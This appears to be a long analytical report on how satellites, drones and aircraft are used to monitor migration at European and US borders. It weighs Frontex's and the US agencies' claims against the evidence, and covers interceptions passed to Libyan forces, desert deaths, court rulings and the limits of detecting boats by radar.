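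Accounts of the rescue differ in some details. The 2025 report places it in the winter and counts four rubber boats. *Satellite Imagery Used by Frontex to Detect and Rescue Migrant Boats*, a post from the time on the blog Migrants at Sea, counts three. Frontex's footnote to one mention of the four boats cites a 2020 article about four shipwrecks off Libya, so someone may have confused two events. Migrants at Sea also wondered whether the image that Frontex released had the full resolution available to the agency, which matters to anyone using the picture to work out how small a boat the service can find.

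The rescue proves that a satellite detection can save lives, but it is harder to say how often this happens. About 154,000 people reached Italy by sea in 2015, and many rescues that year began with a call from a passenger's satellite phone. Frontex had chosen to scan an area where boats were often in distress, and a warship was already nearby, so someone might have found these boats anyway. Calculating a success rate would require the number of scans and an estimate of the boats they missed, and the 2025 report gives neither.

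Frontex acknowledged the difficulty at the time. In *Eurosur tools play key role in boat rescue*, its announcement about another rescue, the head of the Situation Centre, Dirk Vande Ryse, said, "It's very difficult to find small vessels in an open sea." The best performance figures in the 2025 report come from Tuvalu, a Pacific island state that began a programme in December 2021 to find unauthorised vessels in its 750,000 square kilometres of waters, using radar images and satellites that pick up ships' radio emissions. The programme identified about 700 vessels and could match most of them to known ships. Radar placed them within 500 metres of their true position and rarely missed one longer than 30 metres, although it sometimes mistook noise for a ship. A migrant dinghy is about a third of that length and is made of rubber, so these results are little evidence of how well satellites can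 find the boats that European agencies most want to find.

### Catching smugglers' ships

The case is stronger for cargo ships, which are large, made of steel and usually obliged to broadcast their positions. In December 2015 satellite images helped authorities follow the *Munzur*, which was carrying 13 tonnes of drugs. Frontex credits the seizure to Italy in one chapter and to Greece in another. Italy is probably correct, because Frontex's original announcement linked the seizure to Operation Triton, which patrolled the waters off Italy. In 2017 and 2018 the service tracked the *Golendri* and the *Falkvag*, which were carrying contraband cigarettes worth millions of euros. In March 2018 optical images of suspicious loading led the Greek coast guard to the *Daslis* and €4.7 million of smuggled goods.

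These are specific, checkable successes, though they are reported by Frontex and in Copernicus's own publicity. The totals are less informative. Frontex says that operations it coordinated in 2018 seized 158 tonnes of drugs, and cites this to illustrate the critical role of satellite data. It doesn't say how many of those tonnes a satellite helped to find. Police also seize drugs because of informants, phone intercepts and searches in port.

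### Camps and departure points

On land, satellites are better at finding places than at following people. Operation Hera, a Frontex mission off West Africa, is an early example. European officials used images of Mauritanian beaches in negotiations as evidence that migrant boats had set out from there. The images did not need to arrive quickly, because they only had to show where the boats came from.

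European Space Imaging, the vendor behind Frontex's account of Melilla, claims that its images located camps in the hills near the enclave. It also claims that authorities could track large groups before they rushed the fence, and that the warning reduced injuries and saved lives. Frontex repeats this without figures. It is entirely believable that 30 cm images could locate a camp, but much less believable that they could track a group. The hills are only a few kilometres from the fence, so people who set out at dusk can reach it in an hour or two, and an optical satellite can't photograph them in the dark. The police may have learned from the images that a large group was living nearby and might try to cross soon, but they would have needed cameras, patrols or informants to know that a rush had started.

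In the autumn of 2021 thousands of people, many from the Middle East, gathered on the Belarusian side of the Polish border. EU governments accused Belarus of bringing them there to put pressure on the EU. Commercial satellites photographed the camps, and Frontex says the pictures informed governments and the public about the scale of the crisis and helped diplomats and border forces. It cites no source for this. The claim about public information is plausible, because Poland had closed its side of the border zone to reporters and aid workers, though Belarus let some foreign journalists into the camps. Frontex does not explain what the border forces did differently because of the images.

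Frontex also says that EUROSUR monitored the Balkan and eastern Mediterranean routes with Sentinel-2 images and radar, and detected new gathering points in Turkey and Albania. In Sentinel-2's coarse images, a crowd would appear as a slight change of colour at best. Frontex says it combined the images with other news, which may have contributed more to the detections than the images did.

Frontex's chapter on irregular migration uses a case study about humanitarian aid, not enforcement. Researchers trained software on Sentinel-2 images of Colombia from 2015 to 2020 to find new informal settlements, many of them home to Venezuelans who had fled their country's economic collapse. Aid groups and local authorities used the results to decide where to send help. The study is a good example of what free satellite images can do over months and years, but it supports the humanitarian case for monitoring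 more than the border agencies' case.

### Automated analysis on the US-Mexico border

The United States has relied mainly on aircraft. According to Frontex, Customs and Border Protection flies two Predator drones in Arizona with a radar that can detect people walking and find footprints and tyre tracks by comparing scans. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has questioned the programme's efficiency. In one case, cloud hid a group from the drone following it before agents could reach the group.

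The Department of Homeland Security, to which Customs and Border Protection belongs, has also shared images from reconnaissance satellites with the Border Patrol so it could watch busy crossing points. Frontex adds that the agency has used commercial images to monitor raft crossings on the Rio Grande and to look for drug cartels' lookout posts on Mexican hilltops, but it cites only unnamed "reports". A lookout post stays in place, but a raft may cross the river in five minutes, so even 15 evenly spaced satellite passes a day would catch a given crossing about one time in twenty. The images are therefore more likely to show worn landing places than rafts.

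In 2017 DHS's research branch expected commercial satellites to be able to image the border rapidly within five to ten years. To handle the images, its Adaptive Sensor Analytics Project set out to build software that would process them and alert agents to patterns suggesting illegal crossings or smuggling. Frontex writes that this approach is now bearing fruit because several companies can supply daily images of the border. That confirms the forecast about satellites but does not show that the software works, and Frontex gives no detection rates or other results for it.

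Officials' remarks from 2023 suggest that little of this had reached agents on the ground. Nextgov's *Satellite data could boost border security, disaster response* (2023) reports that Dan Steadman of the Border Patrol, speaking at a conference, was still asking for up-to-date satellite images on agents' phones and for software that could tell them where to go to intercept people, which they were working out from shoe prints. Tom Madigan, who managed satellite image collection for DHS, said at the same conference that the department was largely limited to images taken in daylight and clear skies, and that radar images took expertise to use. He also mentioned a shortage of skilled analysts, according to SpaceNews.

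### Spy satellites and the Mexican border

In March 2025, Reuters' *Trump administration directs spy satellite agencies to surveil US-Mexico border* reported that the administration had told two intelligence agencies to turn their satellites on the border region. The National Reconnaissance Office oversees the country's spy satellites, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses the images. Both confirmed that they were supporting border security, and NGA said it had created a task force to do so. Two people familiar with the plan said the government could use AI to search the images for objects or people of interest, much as the military does on the battlefield.

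Reuters could not determine whether the satellites would photograph US territory, and both agencies declined to say. The law generally restricts spy agencies' surveillance of citizens and legal residents. Immigration officers have wider powers within 100 miles of the border, a zone that includes San Diego and El Paso. Paul Rosenzweig, a national security lawyer, told Reuters that agencies following the law should collect images only on the foreign side of the border.

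It is hard to photograph the border by satellite without including American territory. A commercial satellite image 10 km wide and centred on the border fence shows 5 km of each country. El Paso and the Mexican city of Ciudad Juárez face each other across a narrow river, so an image of the border there will include some American streets unless the operator aims well to the south. The more important questions are probably whether analysts may examine that part of the image, search it with software, keep it and share it.

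NGA has since described its border work in public several times without settling the matter. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025), its director said in May that the agency had sent staff to support DHS and Northern Command, the military command responsible for North America, and that its cartographers had produced 7,500 new maps covering all of Latin America in about eight weeks. In August the agency published an outline of its border work, as Jamison (2025) reported in *NGA Using Advanced Geospatial Intelligence for Border Protection*. NGA's *Mapping Security* lists satellite monitoring of "border areas" for smuggling and "pattern of life" analysis, which records routine comings and goings, at suspect locations. It does not specify which side of the border those locations are on. It also lists aerial mapping, which helps to plan enforcement operations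 and assess the impact of infrastructure projects. If those projects include the border wall, the aircraft must also photograph American soil, where the wall stands.

The most recent of these statements came on 25 March 2026, when NGA's deputy director told a congressional subcommittee that the agency routinely supports Customs and Border Protection (Markham, 2026, *National Security Space Programs*). He said that its work had been critical in identifying smuggling routes for interdiction operations, so the support is no longer just a plan. He also said that software does about 30% of the agency's basic analytic work, and that military commands report that its Maven object-detection system has cut the time needed to find an object of interest by up to 80% in some cases. He did not connect either figure to the border.

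Markham described work over US territory, but for disaster relief. After the remains of a typhoon hit western Alaska in October 2025, NGA led image collection, assessed flood damage and supported search and rescue. The agency can therefore photograph US territory when it has an accepted reason. It is unclear from its public statements whether immigration enforcement counts as one.

Reuters' sources also described a "digital wall", in which software would connect sensor towers with satellite and drone feeds and send leads to the authorities. The ground part is being built quickly. *Trump administration's $46 billion 'smart wall' races ahead on the US-Mexico border* (Santana, 2026) describes tall steel fencing combined with sensors and cameras. Arrest figures can't be used to measure what satellites add, because arrests fell steeply before Reuters reported the order. The Border Patrol made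 about 8,300 arrests on the Mexican border in February 2025, down from about 140,000 in February 2024.

### What is in use and what is planned

Frontex's report mixes working services, research projects and hopes, sometimes within a paragraph. The table separates them by the stage each had reached in October 2025.

| System | Purpose | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| EU Vessel Detection Service | Match ships on radar with their broadcasts | In use since 2015 |
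| EU coastal monitoring | Photograph departure beaches in North Africa | In use |
| US radar drones | Find people on foot and their tracks | In use, but from aircraft |
| CALLISTO (EU) | Flag changes in Sentinel images with AI | Research project |
| AGAMENON (EU) | Watch sea routes from Africa from the stratosphere | Project; such platforms are still in testing |
| Digital twin of EU land borders | Simulate events on a computer model | Prize contest |
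| Radar that sees through forest | Find people under trees | Research |
| Satellites dedicated to DHS | Watch the US border | Planned, with no source given |

Two of the report's claims about current ability deserve particular caution. Frontex writes that it detects people hidden behind foliage, trailer covers or boat covers, but its source is a February 2014 news item about a study it had commissioned. In the report's chapter on limits, Frontex writes that neither optical satellites nor current radar satellites can see through dense foliage. Frontex also credits "recent upgrades" with making smaller boats visible, but cites a blog post from October 2015.

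### The limits that Frontex lists

Frontex is franker in the chapter on limits than in the rest of the report. It concedes that a satellite may photograph a stretch of border only once a day or less, so groups can cross between passes and smugglers who know the schedule can time crossings to avoid them. A group walking at 3 km an hour covers 30 km in ten hours of darkness, though its trail remains, as does any gap it cut in the fence. Satellites are therefore better suited to showing where people usually cross than to catching a particular group. Frontex describes a similar division of labour on the US border, where satellites give strategic warning while drones and ground units intercept people.

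Frontex also lists weather, darkness and resolution as limits on satellite monitoring. Even a clear picture of a pickup truck doesn't show what is inside, so the agency concludes that border forces still need informants and officers on the ground.

Border agencies can order more satellite images than their analysts can examine, and by the time someone flags a crossing, the people may be gone. Frontex wants more automation for this reason, but false detections send patrols to look for boats that don't exist. Agencies also struggle to combine satellite images with ground radar and camera feeds, which arrive in different formats and at different speeds, and EU countries face legal and political obstacles to sharing data about their borders.

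People who want to avoid detection adapt. Frontex says that smugglers and migrants may travel under cloud or on moonless nights, hide under camouflaged tarpaulins or set out decoys to confuse the software. Drug traffickers have learned drones' routes and timing, and in one case cartels interfered with the satellite navigation of US drones to throw them off course. Ships can broadcast false positions. Frontex's suggested responses include less predictable satellite schedules, which would cost more. It is also concerned that poorer countries with difficult borders may be unable to afford 30 cm images and hourly radar.

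Privacy comes last on Frontex's list. The agency accepts that constant monitoring can accidentally capture civilians' activities and that someone could misuse the images to track vulnerable groups. It wants border agencies to use the images only for their intended law-enforcement purpose, but also to use them to direct rescues. These demands are consistent only if the rules count rescue as one of the purposes from the start. Frontex cites the EU's data-protection regulation and AI Act as safeguards, without explaining how either would apply to an image of a beach in Libya.

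## The critics' case, and whether detection leads to rescue or interception

Most critics of border surveillance accept that it finds boats in trouble. Their complaint is about whom the agencies then tell, and who arrives.

Critics argue that European agencies look for migrants far beyond Europe's borders, where nobody can yet apply for asylum, and pass their positions to Libyan forces. Privacy International mentions this sharing in its explainer, and Human Rights Watch (2022) calls it complicity in abuse. Critics also argue that migrants who expect to be seen take longer and more dangerous routes, and that governments justify the equipment as a way of saving lives but use it mainly to keep people out. Each claim needs its own evidence. There is good evidence that Frontex's detections lead to returns, but the evidence for the other claims is patchier, and very little of the evidence overall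 concerns satellites.

Amnesty International's *Advocacy Briefing for Defending the Rights of Refugees, Asylum Seekers, and Migrants* (2025) counts satellites and drones among the high-risk technologies used in migration policy, and argues that governments must ban any technology whose harm they cannot prevent or reduce. Whether satellites belong in that category depends on what happens after a detection.

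### The duty to rescue and the ban on returns

A ship's captain who learns of people in distress at sea must go to help them, unless this would seriously endanger the ship. Under a 1979 convention, coastal states divide the sea into search and rescue regions. Each region has a coordination centre, which organises rescues and must get survivors to a place of safety. Since 2018 Libya has had its own region, which extends far into international waters.

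A separate rule, non-refoulement, forbids states to send anyone to a place where they would face a real risk of persecution or other serious abuse. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights applied it at sea, ruling against Italy because its ships had picked up about 200 people in 2009 and taken them back to Libya. Conditions in Libya make the rule no easier to satisfy now. *The Cost of EU-Libya Migration Cooperation* (2026), by the International Commission of Jurists and Libya Crimes Watch, calls the violations against migrants there egregious. The medical charity MSF (2026) notes that the European Commission itself accepts that it cannot guarantee migrants' safety in Libya.

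An Italian ship that picks people up off Tripoli is not allowed to land them there, but a Libyan ship will. Border Forensics, a research group that investigates border violence, uses the term "refoulement by proxy" in its study *Airborne Complicity* for cases where a European plane tells the Libyan ship where to go. Frontex argues that it is legally obliged only to inform the responsible rescue centre, according to *FM v Frontex*, a page about a lawsuit supported by the migrants' organisation Refugees in Libya. In much of the central Mediterranean, that centre is nominally Libyan.

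The two duties conflict less than this suggests. When Frontex tells the Libyan authorities about a sinking boat, it can also tell the Italian and Maltese authorities and every ship within range at the same time. Much of the dispute is therefore about who else Frontex alerts.

### Detection before anyone can claim asylum

EU asylum law covers applications that people make on a member state's territory, which includes its territorial waters, usually 22 km wide. A slow boat from Libya to Lampedusa is outside those waters for about 25 of its 27 hours at sea. If a Libyan crew reaches it during those hours, nobody aboard gets the chance to ask for protection in Europe. This part of the critics' case rests mostly on geography, and the agencies hardly contest it.

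Some of the passengers would not qualify for asylum, as officials can point out, but camera footage cannot show which ones. The ban on returning people to torture also protects everyone, refugee or not.

The point applies most strongly to Frontex's satellite monitoring of North African beaches. Frontex defends its surveillance at sea mainly by citing its duty to alert rescue centres, but that duty gives no reason to report a dinghy on dry sand, which is not in distress. The published counts of interceptions also cover only those at sea, so they leave out anyone whom police stopped on shore after seeing an image.

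### What happens after Frontex finds a boat

*How Europe's Border Agency Works With Libya to Turn Back Migrants* (Urbina, 2021) describes one case. At about 5 p.m. on 4 February 2021, a plane circled a raft carrying more than a hundred people, roughly 70 miles north of Libya, and streamed video to Frontex's headquarters in Warsaw. Two hours later, a Libyan coast guard cutter caught up with the raft, well outside Libyan waters.

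Human Rights Watch and Border Forensics reconstructed a single day, 30 July 2021, in much more detail. Most aircraft broadcast their position by radio, as ships do with AIS, and volunteers collect the signals. The researchers bought these tracks for the planes and the drone that private companies fly for Frontex. A drone on patrol flies straight lines, so a loop or sharp turn suggests that its operator has seen something. Human Rights Watch places the first such loop at 05:20 GMT, probably over a small wooden boat with about 20 men aboard. Libyan forces later intercepted the boat inside Malta's search and rescue region. The crew of the *Sea-Watch 3*, a ship belonging to the German rescue charity Sea-Watch, happened to see the interception, but the charity had received no alert from Frontex. Frontex's database records five detections that day, and the positions of the five interceptions in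 classified EU documents seem to match at least three of the drone's manoeuvres.

An early alert would have given the *Sea-Watch 3* a chance of arriving first, and the men some chance of landing in Europe. At 05:20 the ship was 30 nautical miles to the south, busy with another rescue, and at 12 knots it would have needed two and a half hours to reach them. Border Forensics describes the ship as close by and ready to help, which was evidently true later in the day but not at the time of the first loop.

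The figures for the whole year come largely from Frontex. In 2021 its planes and drone made 433 detections in the central Mediterranean. Libyan forces took back about 32,400 people that year, and Border Forensics attributes roughly 10,000 of these returns, almost a third, to Frontex's surveillance. Frontex told Human Rights Watch that it sent 21 mayday calls, which alert every ship in the area, between January 2020 and April 2022. That is about nine a year, or around one for every fifty detections if the 2021 rate held throughout.

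According to Human Rights Watch (2022), Frontex responds that it must alert all coastal authorities, including Libya's, when it spots a boat in distress, and that it sends a mayday only when people are about to lose their lives. Human Rights Watch objects that any overcrowded, unseaworthy boat on the open sea is in danger, and says the UN's human rights and refugee chiefs take a similar view. *Frontex should no longer hand over refugees* (2024) reports that the legal group front-LEX accuses Frontex of also giving North African coast guards the positions of boats that are not in distress.

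These two criticisms are in tension, because if every overloaded dinghy is in distress, Frontex is right to report each one to the responsible centre. But Frontex is also inconsistent, because it treats the danger as serious enough to write to Tripoli but not serious enough to call the nearest ship. Concern for the passengers' safety does not easily explain this, since a mayday can only bring help sooner. Reluctance to have a charity's ship take the people to Italy would explain it, although the figures cannot prove a motive.

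Sea-Watch reports in *Insights into their ongoing and unpunished aerial complicity in human rights violations* that Frontex often informs only the Libyans, even when other ships are nearby. Sea-Watch's aircrews are well placed to notice that no mayday went out on the radio. But they cannot see who received an email, so their observations do not rule out a message to Rome or Malta.

Later disclosures have added to the record:

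- Refugees in Libya counts 2,200 emails with boats' positions from Frontex to Libyan recipients between 2021 and 2023, or about two a day. Several may concern the same boat.
- Fayol and Harari (2026), in *Refoulement des migrants vers la Libye*, used internal documents from Irini, an EU naval operation, to count more than 23,500 people whose "rescue" Frontex left to Libyan forces between 2019 and 2024.
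- *Frontex spends half a billion on aerial surveillance* (2024) reports at least 240 further cases that Liminal, a research project at the University of Bologna, had documented.

The counts come from different records and probably overlap, so they can't simply be added together. They also don't support the claim by Refugees in Libya that Libyan authorities could not detect boats at sea without Frontex's surveillance. If Frontex contributed to a third of the returns in 2021, Libyan forces carried out the other two thirds without its recorded help. Ending the flights would have prevented at most those 10,000 returns, and the Libyans would surely have found some of the boats on their own.

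Monroy (2026), in *Sea-Watch recovers drowned people in the Mediterranean and criticises EU*, reports a sharp rise in the information that Frontex shares with Libya. Mcneil (2026), in *EU officials meet to strengthen border agency as activists sue*, describes activists presenting new evidence on 1 October, the day EU ministers met to discuss border surveillance. The most serious recent allegation is that on 19 June 2026 Frontex gave Libyan forces the position of a boat with children aboard and then watched them run it over. It comes from an investigation by the news site EUobserver, based partly on an internal fundamental-rights report and summarised by Refugees in Libya.

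European governments also present Libya's coast guard as a partner against smugglers, who put people to sea in unseaworthy boats. Lighthouse Reports' *Frontex in the Central Mediterranean* describes both this version, in which Europe is helping a neighbour build a proper rescue service, and the critics' version, in which the rescue service is a cover for interceptions that Europeans direct. The career of Abd al-Rahman al-Milad, known as Bija, makes the first version harder to defend. According to Fayol and Harari, he led coast guard forces while under UN sanctions for his role in a network trafficking people and oil, until gunmen killed him in September 2024.

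### What the flight data can show

Border Forensics also compared the hours that Frontex's aircraft flew in 2021 and 2022 with the number of Libyan interceptions, and found that days with more flying tended to have more interceptions. It calls the correlation statistically significant, and describes its strength as "moderate" in one place and "moderate-to-strong" in another. The flight records run from May 2020 to September 2022 and have gaps because volunteers have few receivers near the area.

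Calm weather could produce the same correlation even if Frontex played no part in the interceptions. On a calm day more boats leave, planes fly longer and Libyan crews are readier to go out. A researcher could test this by comparing days with similar waves and similar numbers of departures, or by looking at days when a plane stayed on the ground for a reason unconnected with the sea, such as a broken engine. The correlation is the weakest part of the case because it uses daily totals, which cannot link particular detections to particular interceptions as Frontex's own incident records and emails do.

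The other statistical result, from Border Forensics, is a lack of correlation between flying time and the death rate. Human Rights Watch goes too far in concluding that the flights have had no meaningful impact on deaths. Deaths at sea are badly recorded, and a single shipwreck can change a year's figures, so a real effect in either direction could easily go unnoticed. But Frontex claims that its flights save lives, and it more than doubled its flying time over the central Mediterranean, from 1,396 hours in 2018 to 2,869 in 2021. It ought to be able to show some effect from an increase that large.

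All of this evidence concerns planes and a drone, and only part of it applies to satellites. An aircraft can circle a boat, film it and update its position until a ship arrives, while a satellite takes one picture as it passes. After the two hours that the cutter needed in February 2021, a boat travelling at 6 knots could have been anywhere within about 1,550 square kilometres. Satellite images are therefore more likely to be used to direct a plane to the area than to guide a cutter on their own. The evidence about who receives a boat's position still applies, because the same agency makes that decision whichever sensor found the boat.

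### Deaths in the Arizona desert

The best research on whether surveillance pushes people onto deadlier routes comes from the US-Mexico border. Since 1994 the Border Patrol has followed a strategy called Prevention Through Deterrence, which concentrates agents, barriers and sensors around border towns so that anyone crossing without permission has to go through harsher country. The Border Patrol's budget rose from $400 million in 1994 to $4.9 billion in 2021. Truthout's *Growth of Borderland Policing Is Making Migration Deadlier* quotes Doris Meissner, who ran the immigration service when the strategy began, as saying, "We did believe that geography would be an ally to us." Moving people onto harder ground was therefore the declared intention, but how much of the shift and how many of the deaths are due to surveillance still needs testing.

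In *Mortality, Surveillance and the Tertiary "Funnel Effect" on the U.S.-Mexico Border*, Chambers, Boyce and colleagues (2021) studied one busy corridor between the Mexican state of Sonora and Arizona. They used a model from archaeology and military science that estimates how much energy a person uses to walk across a landscape. They compared its results with changes in border infrastructure and the places where searchers had recovered human remains. The locations of surveillance technology, migrants' routes and remains were significantly correlated. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the technology consisted of underground motion sensors and watchtowers with radar, and the Border Patrol brought in more agents at about the same time.

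Towers and remains would lie near each other even if no one ever changed route, because the government builds towers where it expects people to cross, and people die where they cross. If the theory is right, routes and deaths should also move to rougher ground out of a tower's sight after it goes up. The comparison over time by Chambers and colleagues is designed to test this, so it is stronger evidence than a single map. But the deaths are hard to date, because remains may lie in the desert for years before anyone finds them.

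Border walls are a rival explanation for migrant deaths. *Border Walls and Death on the US–Mexico Border* (2024) mapped clusters of migrant deaths in southern Arizona before and after the law that funded the walls, and found a substantial increase afterwards. In *The corral apparatus*, Boyce and Chambers (2021) modelled walls, checkpoints and surveillance towers as one system across two corridors, and found a meaningful relationship with deaths over time. Their result does not show what the towers alone contributed.

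Jones points out in *Prevention-by-Deterrence Policies Have Counterintuitive Relationship to Migrant Death Crisis* that deaths in the Border Patrol's Tucson sector stayed high while crossings declined, which means that crossing became more dangerous. If 200 people die among 100,000 who cross, and later 200 die among 50,000, each traveller's risk has doubled. Jones attributes the increased risk to changes in how people cross. The Border Patrol blames smugglers, who lead people into remote desert and abandon those who cannot keep up, and says its agents rescue many of them. Smugglers do abandon people and agents do rescue them, but smugglers use the remote routes largely because agents watch the easy ones, so the smugglers' cruelty does not count against the theory.

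These findings transfer poorly to satellites. People can walk around a fixed tower's field of view, but a satellite image covers the valley and the mountain beside it equally. To avoid an optical satellite, people have to change when they move, for instance by waiting for cloud or darkness. At sea, that could well mean rougher water and a smaller chance that a passing ship sees a capsized boat, but this is an inference that the Arizona studies do not test.

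### Equipment for rescue, or for enforcement

Privacy International objects that drones replaced ships. Frontex's drones reportedly appeared over the Mediterranean soon after the end of Operation Sophia, the EU's main naval mission there. A ship that meets a sinking boat has to take the people aboard, while a drone can only report it. The tender for a €100 million drone contract in 2020 specified thermal and daylight cameras and a maritime radar, with equipment for locating satellite and mobile phones as an option. All of this equipment would be as useful for interception as for rescue.

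EUROSUR was meant for both rescue and enforcement from the beginning, so it is fairer to criticize the balance between them than to say that officials turned a rescue system to enforcement. Border Forensics reports that, in Frontex's incident database, aerial surveillance played a large part in interceptions by Libya and very little part in finding boats whose passengers landed in Italy or Malta.

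Frontex answers with its rescue figures. *Frontex Annual Activity Report 2024* (Riehle, 2025) records that the agency handled 1,599 search and rescue incidents in 2024 and assisted 65,919 people at sea. Critics who call its talk of saving lives empty ought to take that number seriously. But the total covers all the agency's work at sea, and does not separate the boats that aircraft found or the people who ended up in Libya. More recently, BalticWind.EU (2026) reports 5,060 flight hours and about 7,900 detections so far that year, and mentions a single flight that detected 73 contacts, none of them suspicious. A "detection" can evidently be any vessel, so the total does not show how many migrants' boats the planes found or what became of them.

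### What Frontex's own rights officer found

Frontex's Fundamental Rights Office is independent of the agency's director and had 52 monitors at the end of 2025. In its latest annual report, published in July (Frontex, 2026), the office accepts the central claims of both sides. It considers aerial surveillance beyond the border "critically important" for saving people in distress, but says that passing sightings to countries accused of serious violations against migrants remains a serious concern. It also says it continued to receive reports of gunfire at migrants' boats and charities' ships during rescues by Libyan authorities.

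The monitors now have full access to the room from which Frontex runs the flights. In 2025 the office opened 47 investigations into serious incidents, four of them in Libya and three in Tunisia. It closed 42, and in seven of these it concluded that a violation had probably occurred and that Frontex officers could have affected events. Two of the seven concerned aerial surveillance. This is a small number compared with thousands of returns, but the office warns that its case count does not measure the number of violations, because it investigates only incidents that someone reports and that involve Frontex.

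The office's findings lead to little action. Of 53 cases it closed between January 2024 and June 2025 with a violation likely or proven, it knows of six that an independent body or a court then investigated. Article 46 of Frontex's founding regulation lets the agency's director suspend an activity over serious or persistent violations. eucrim's *Annual Report 2025*, which summarises the work of Frontex's outside advisers on rights, records that he did not suspend or hold back any activity on those grounds in 2025.

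Frontex has extended its surveillance flights to the Atlantic, operating from Cabo Verde. The rights officer had asked for an operational framework and protective measures before the launch, partly because the service might later cover the waters of Senegal and Mauritania. Frontex's *2025 in brief* describes the flights as helping to save lives at sea. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed further powers, including a force that can deploy within 24 hours. The Brussels Times' *EU border control* (2026) reports the Commission's argument that illegal crossings have more than halved in two years. Amnesty International USA's *EU* (2026) objects that the proposal widens what Frontex may do outside the EU without widening its human rights obligations. A fall in arrivals cannot settle that disagreement, because people detained by Libyan forces reduce arrivals just as much as people who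 decide to stay at home.

### What the courts have decided

Migrants who sue Frontex are at a disadvantage because the agency holds most of the evidence. Alaa Hamoudi, a Syrian, says that he landed on the Greek island of Samos in April 2020 to seek asylum. He says that police took his group's phones, put the group back to sea and left them there until a Turkish coast guard boat picked them up the next day, and that a Frontex surveillance plane flew over several times. The EU's General Court dismissed his claim for damages because he could not prove conclusively that he had been there.

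In December 2025 the higher court overturned that decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Action for damages brought against Frontex in a case of pushback* (2025) explains that demanding conclusive proof could give Frontex immunity in practice. A claimant needs only evidence that is detailed, specific and consistent enough to make the account credible at first sight, and Hamoudi's own statement and a press article sufficed. The General Court must then obtain the relevant records from Frontex and decide the case again, so Frontex has not yet lost. The court's *Joint return operations* (2025) records that on the same day the judges revived most of a claim by a Syrian family whom Greece and Frontex had transferred to Turkey within days of their arrival.

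Libyan interceptions are harder to challenge in court. *On Frontex's Operational Powers, Allocation of Responsibility for Fundamental Rights Violations* (Carlier and Frasca, 2026) discusses the two rulings alongside *S.S. and Others v Italy*, a complaint about a Libyan interception that the European Court of Human Rights declared inadmissible. The court held that Italy had not controlled the waters or the Libyan crew, so the people at sea were outside Italy's jurisdiction.

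*FM v Frontex*, which was still pending in October 2026, bears directly on detections. FM, a Sudanese man in hiding in Libya, wants the General Court to declare that Frontex broke the law by continuing to send boats' positions to Libyan recipients. In April 2025 the court declined to dismiss the case early and ordered Frontex to respond on the substance. Georgios Athanasiou's *Frontex Under Scrutiny* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) argues that the Hamoudi ruling should help FM, and that sending a boat's position can count as a cause of the abuse that follows, even though Libyans commit it.

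The first half of that argument seems optimistic. The lighter burden of proof helps someone who was there, and Hamoudi seeks damages for something he says happened to him. FM asks the court to find a failure to act and fears future harm, so he has no interception to give evidence about. His stronger evidence is the emails, which show what Frontex sent and when. The judges will have to decide whether the agency could lawfully keep sending them while knowing where the passengers would end up.

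### The records that would settle the dispute

Frontex could answer most of the factual questions from its own files. The record for each boat would need to include the time and position of the detection, the type of sensor, whether the duty officer judged the boat to be in distress, and which other vessels were within a few hours' sailing. It would also need to list every authority and ship that received the position, the minute each received it, who reached the boat, how many people were alive and where they landed. With records for a few hundred boats, anybody could count how often a rescue ship was closer than the Libyan cutter but received no alert. They could also count how many people reached a European port because a plane had seen them, which is the figure Frontex most needs to defend itself.

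Frontex has resisted smaller disclosures than this. It processed 27 of 30 information requests from Human Rights Watch and Border Forensics, identified thousands of relevant documents and released 86, many of them heavily redacted. Sea-Watch sued for the records of 30 July 2021. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that the General Court largely upheld Frontex's right to withhold them on security grounds, but found that it had wrongly failed to acknowledge that more than 100 photographs existed. Frontex then sought its legal costs from Sea-Watch, according to Statewatch's *Frontex chases human rights activists for thousands of euros in court costs* (2025). Security is a reasonable ground for keeping a patrol's position secret on the day, but a poor one for withholding the outcome of a detection from several years ago.

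For the Arizona dispute, researchers would need the dates on which each tower and sensor began working, estimates of how many people crossed each valley, and dates of death instead of dates of discovery. For satellites, they lack a list of the images Frontex ordered of beaches and boats, who received each one, and what the recipients' forces did next. Outsiders can reconstruct a little of this. Privacy International describes a German group, Space-Eye, that is developing software to find migrants' boats in old satellite images, reportedly from Planet, and check whether the authorities did their duty. Planet's daily images are too coarse to show a dinghy clearly, so the group will mostly find larger boats, and the images won't show who received the coordinates.

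## What automated analysis can reveal about people

Frontex contradicts itself on whether satellites can identify a person. Early in its 2025 report on Earth observation, it credits its surveillance service with real-time "detection, identification and tracking" of moving targets, including individuals. In the chapter on limits, it concedes that even 30 cm images can be used to detect a person but not to identify one. Aircraft may explain some of the difference, because the service uses aerial sensors as well as satellites. But the first statement also groups together abilities that require very different evidence. A single image is enough to detect a boat. Tracking it requires more images, taken close enough together to avoid confusing it with another boat. Identifying a passenger requires a name or something that leads to one, which no satellite image contains.

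### Finding a rubber boat with radar

Researchers have few radar images that they know show a rubber boat. To get some, Peter Lanz and colleagues put a 12-metre inflatable on a lake near Berlin and collected images of it from several satellites, in two campaigns lasting about six months. Lanz writes in his thesis, *The InflateSAR Campaign* (2024), that the aim was to give civilian rescue teams images to help them search for boats in distress. Passengers also reflect radar, because human bodies are mostly water. For a paper on the same project, Lanz, Marino and colleagues (2023) therefore sat four volunteers on the floor of an empty room and measured their radar echoes. They also experimented with bags of soaked clay pebbles, evidently as stand-ins for people.

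In an earlier test, Lanz, Marino and colleagues (2021) compared eleven detection methods on images from the German satellite TerraSAR-X. The standard method, which looks for unusually bright pixels, scored 95 overall. The score appears to be the area under the ROC curve, in percent. This is the chance that a method ranks a random patch of boat above a random patch of water, so guessing would score 50. The standard method's score fell to 76 when the satellite looked down steeply, which makes the water look brighter. A new method scored 100, but the team had only six images of the type it needs.

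A detector can have a high score of this kind and still be useless at sea, because a radar image contains so much water. *xView3-SAR* (2022) is a collection of 991 Sentinel-1 images for training ship detectors, each with about 717 million pixels. A detector that mistook one water pixel in a million for a boat would raise about 700 false alarms per image. It is hard to tell from a score of 95 whether a method can raise fewer false alarms than this and still find the boat. The results were probably also better on the lake than they would be at sea, where there are more waves to cause errors.

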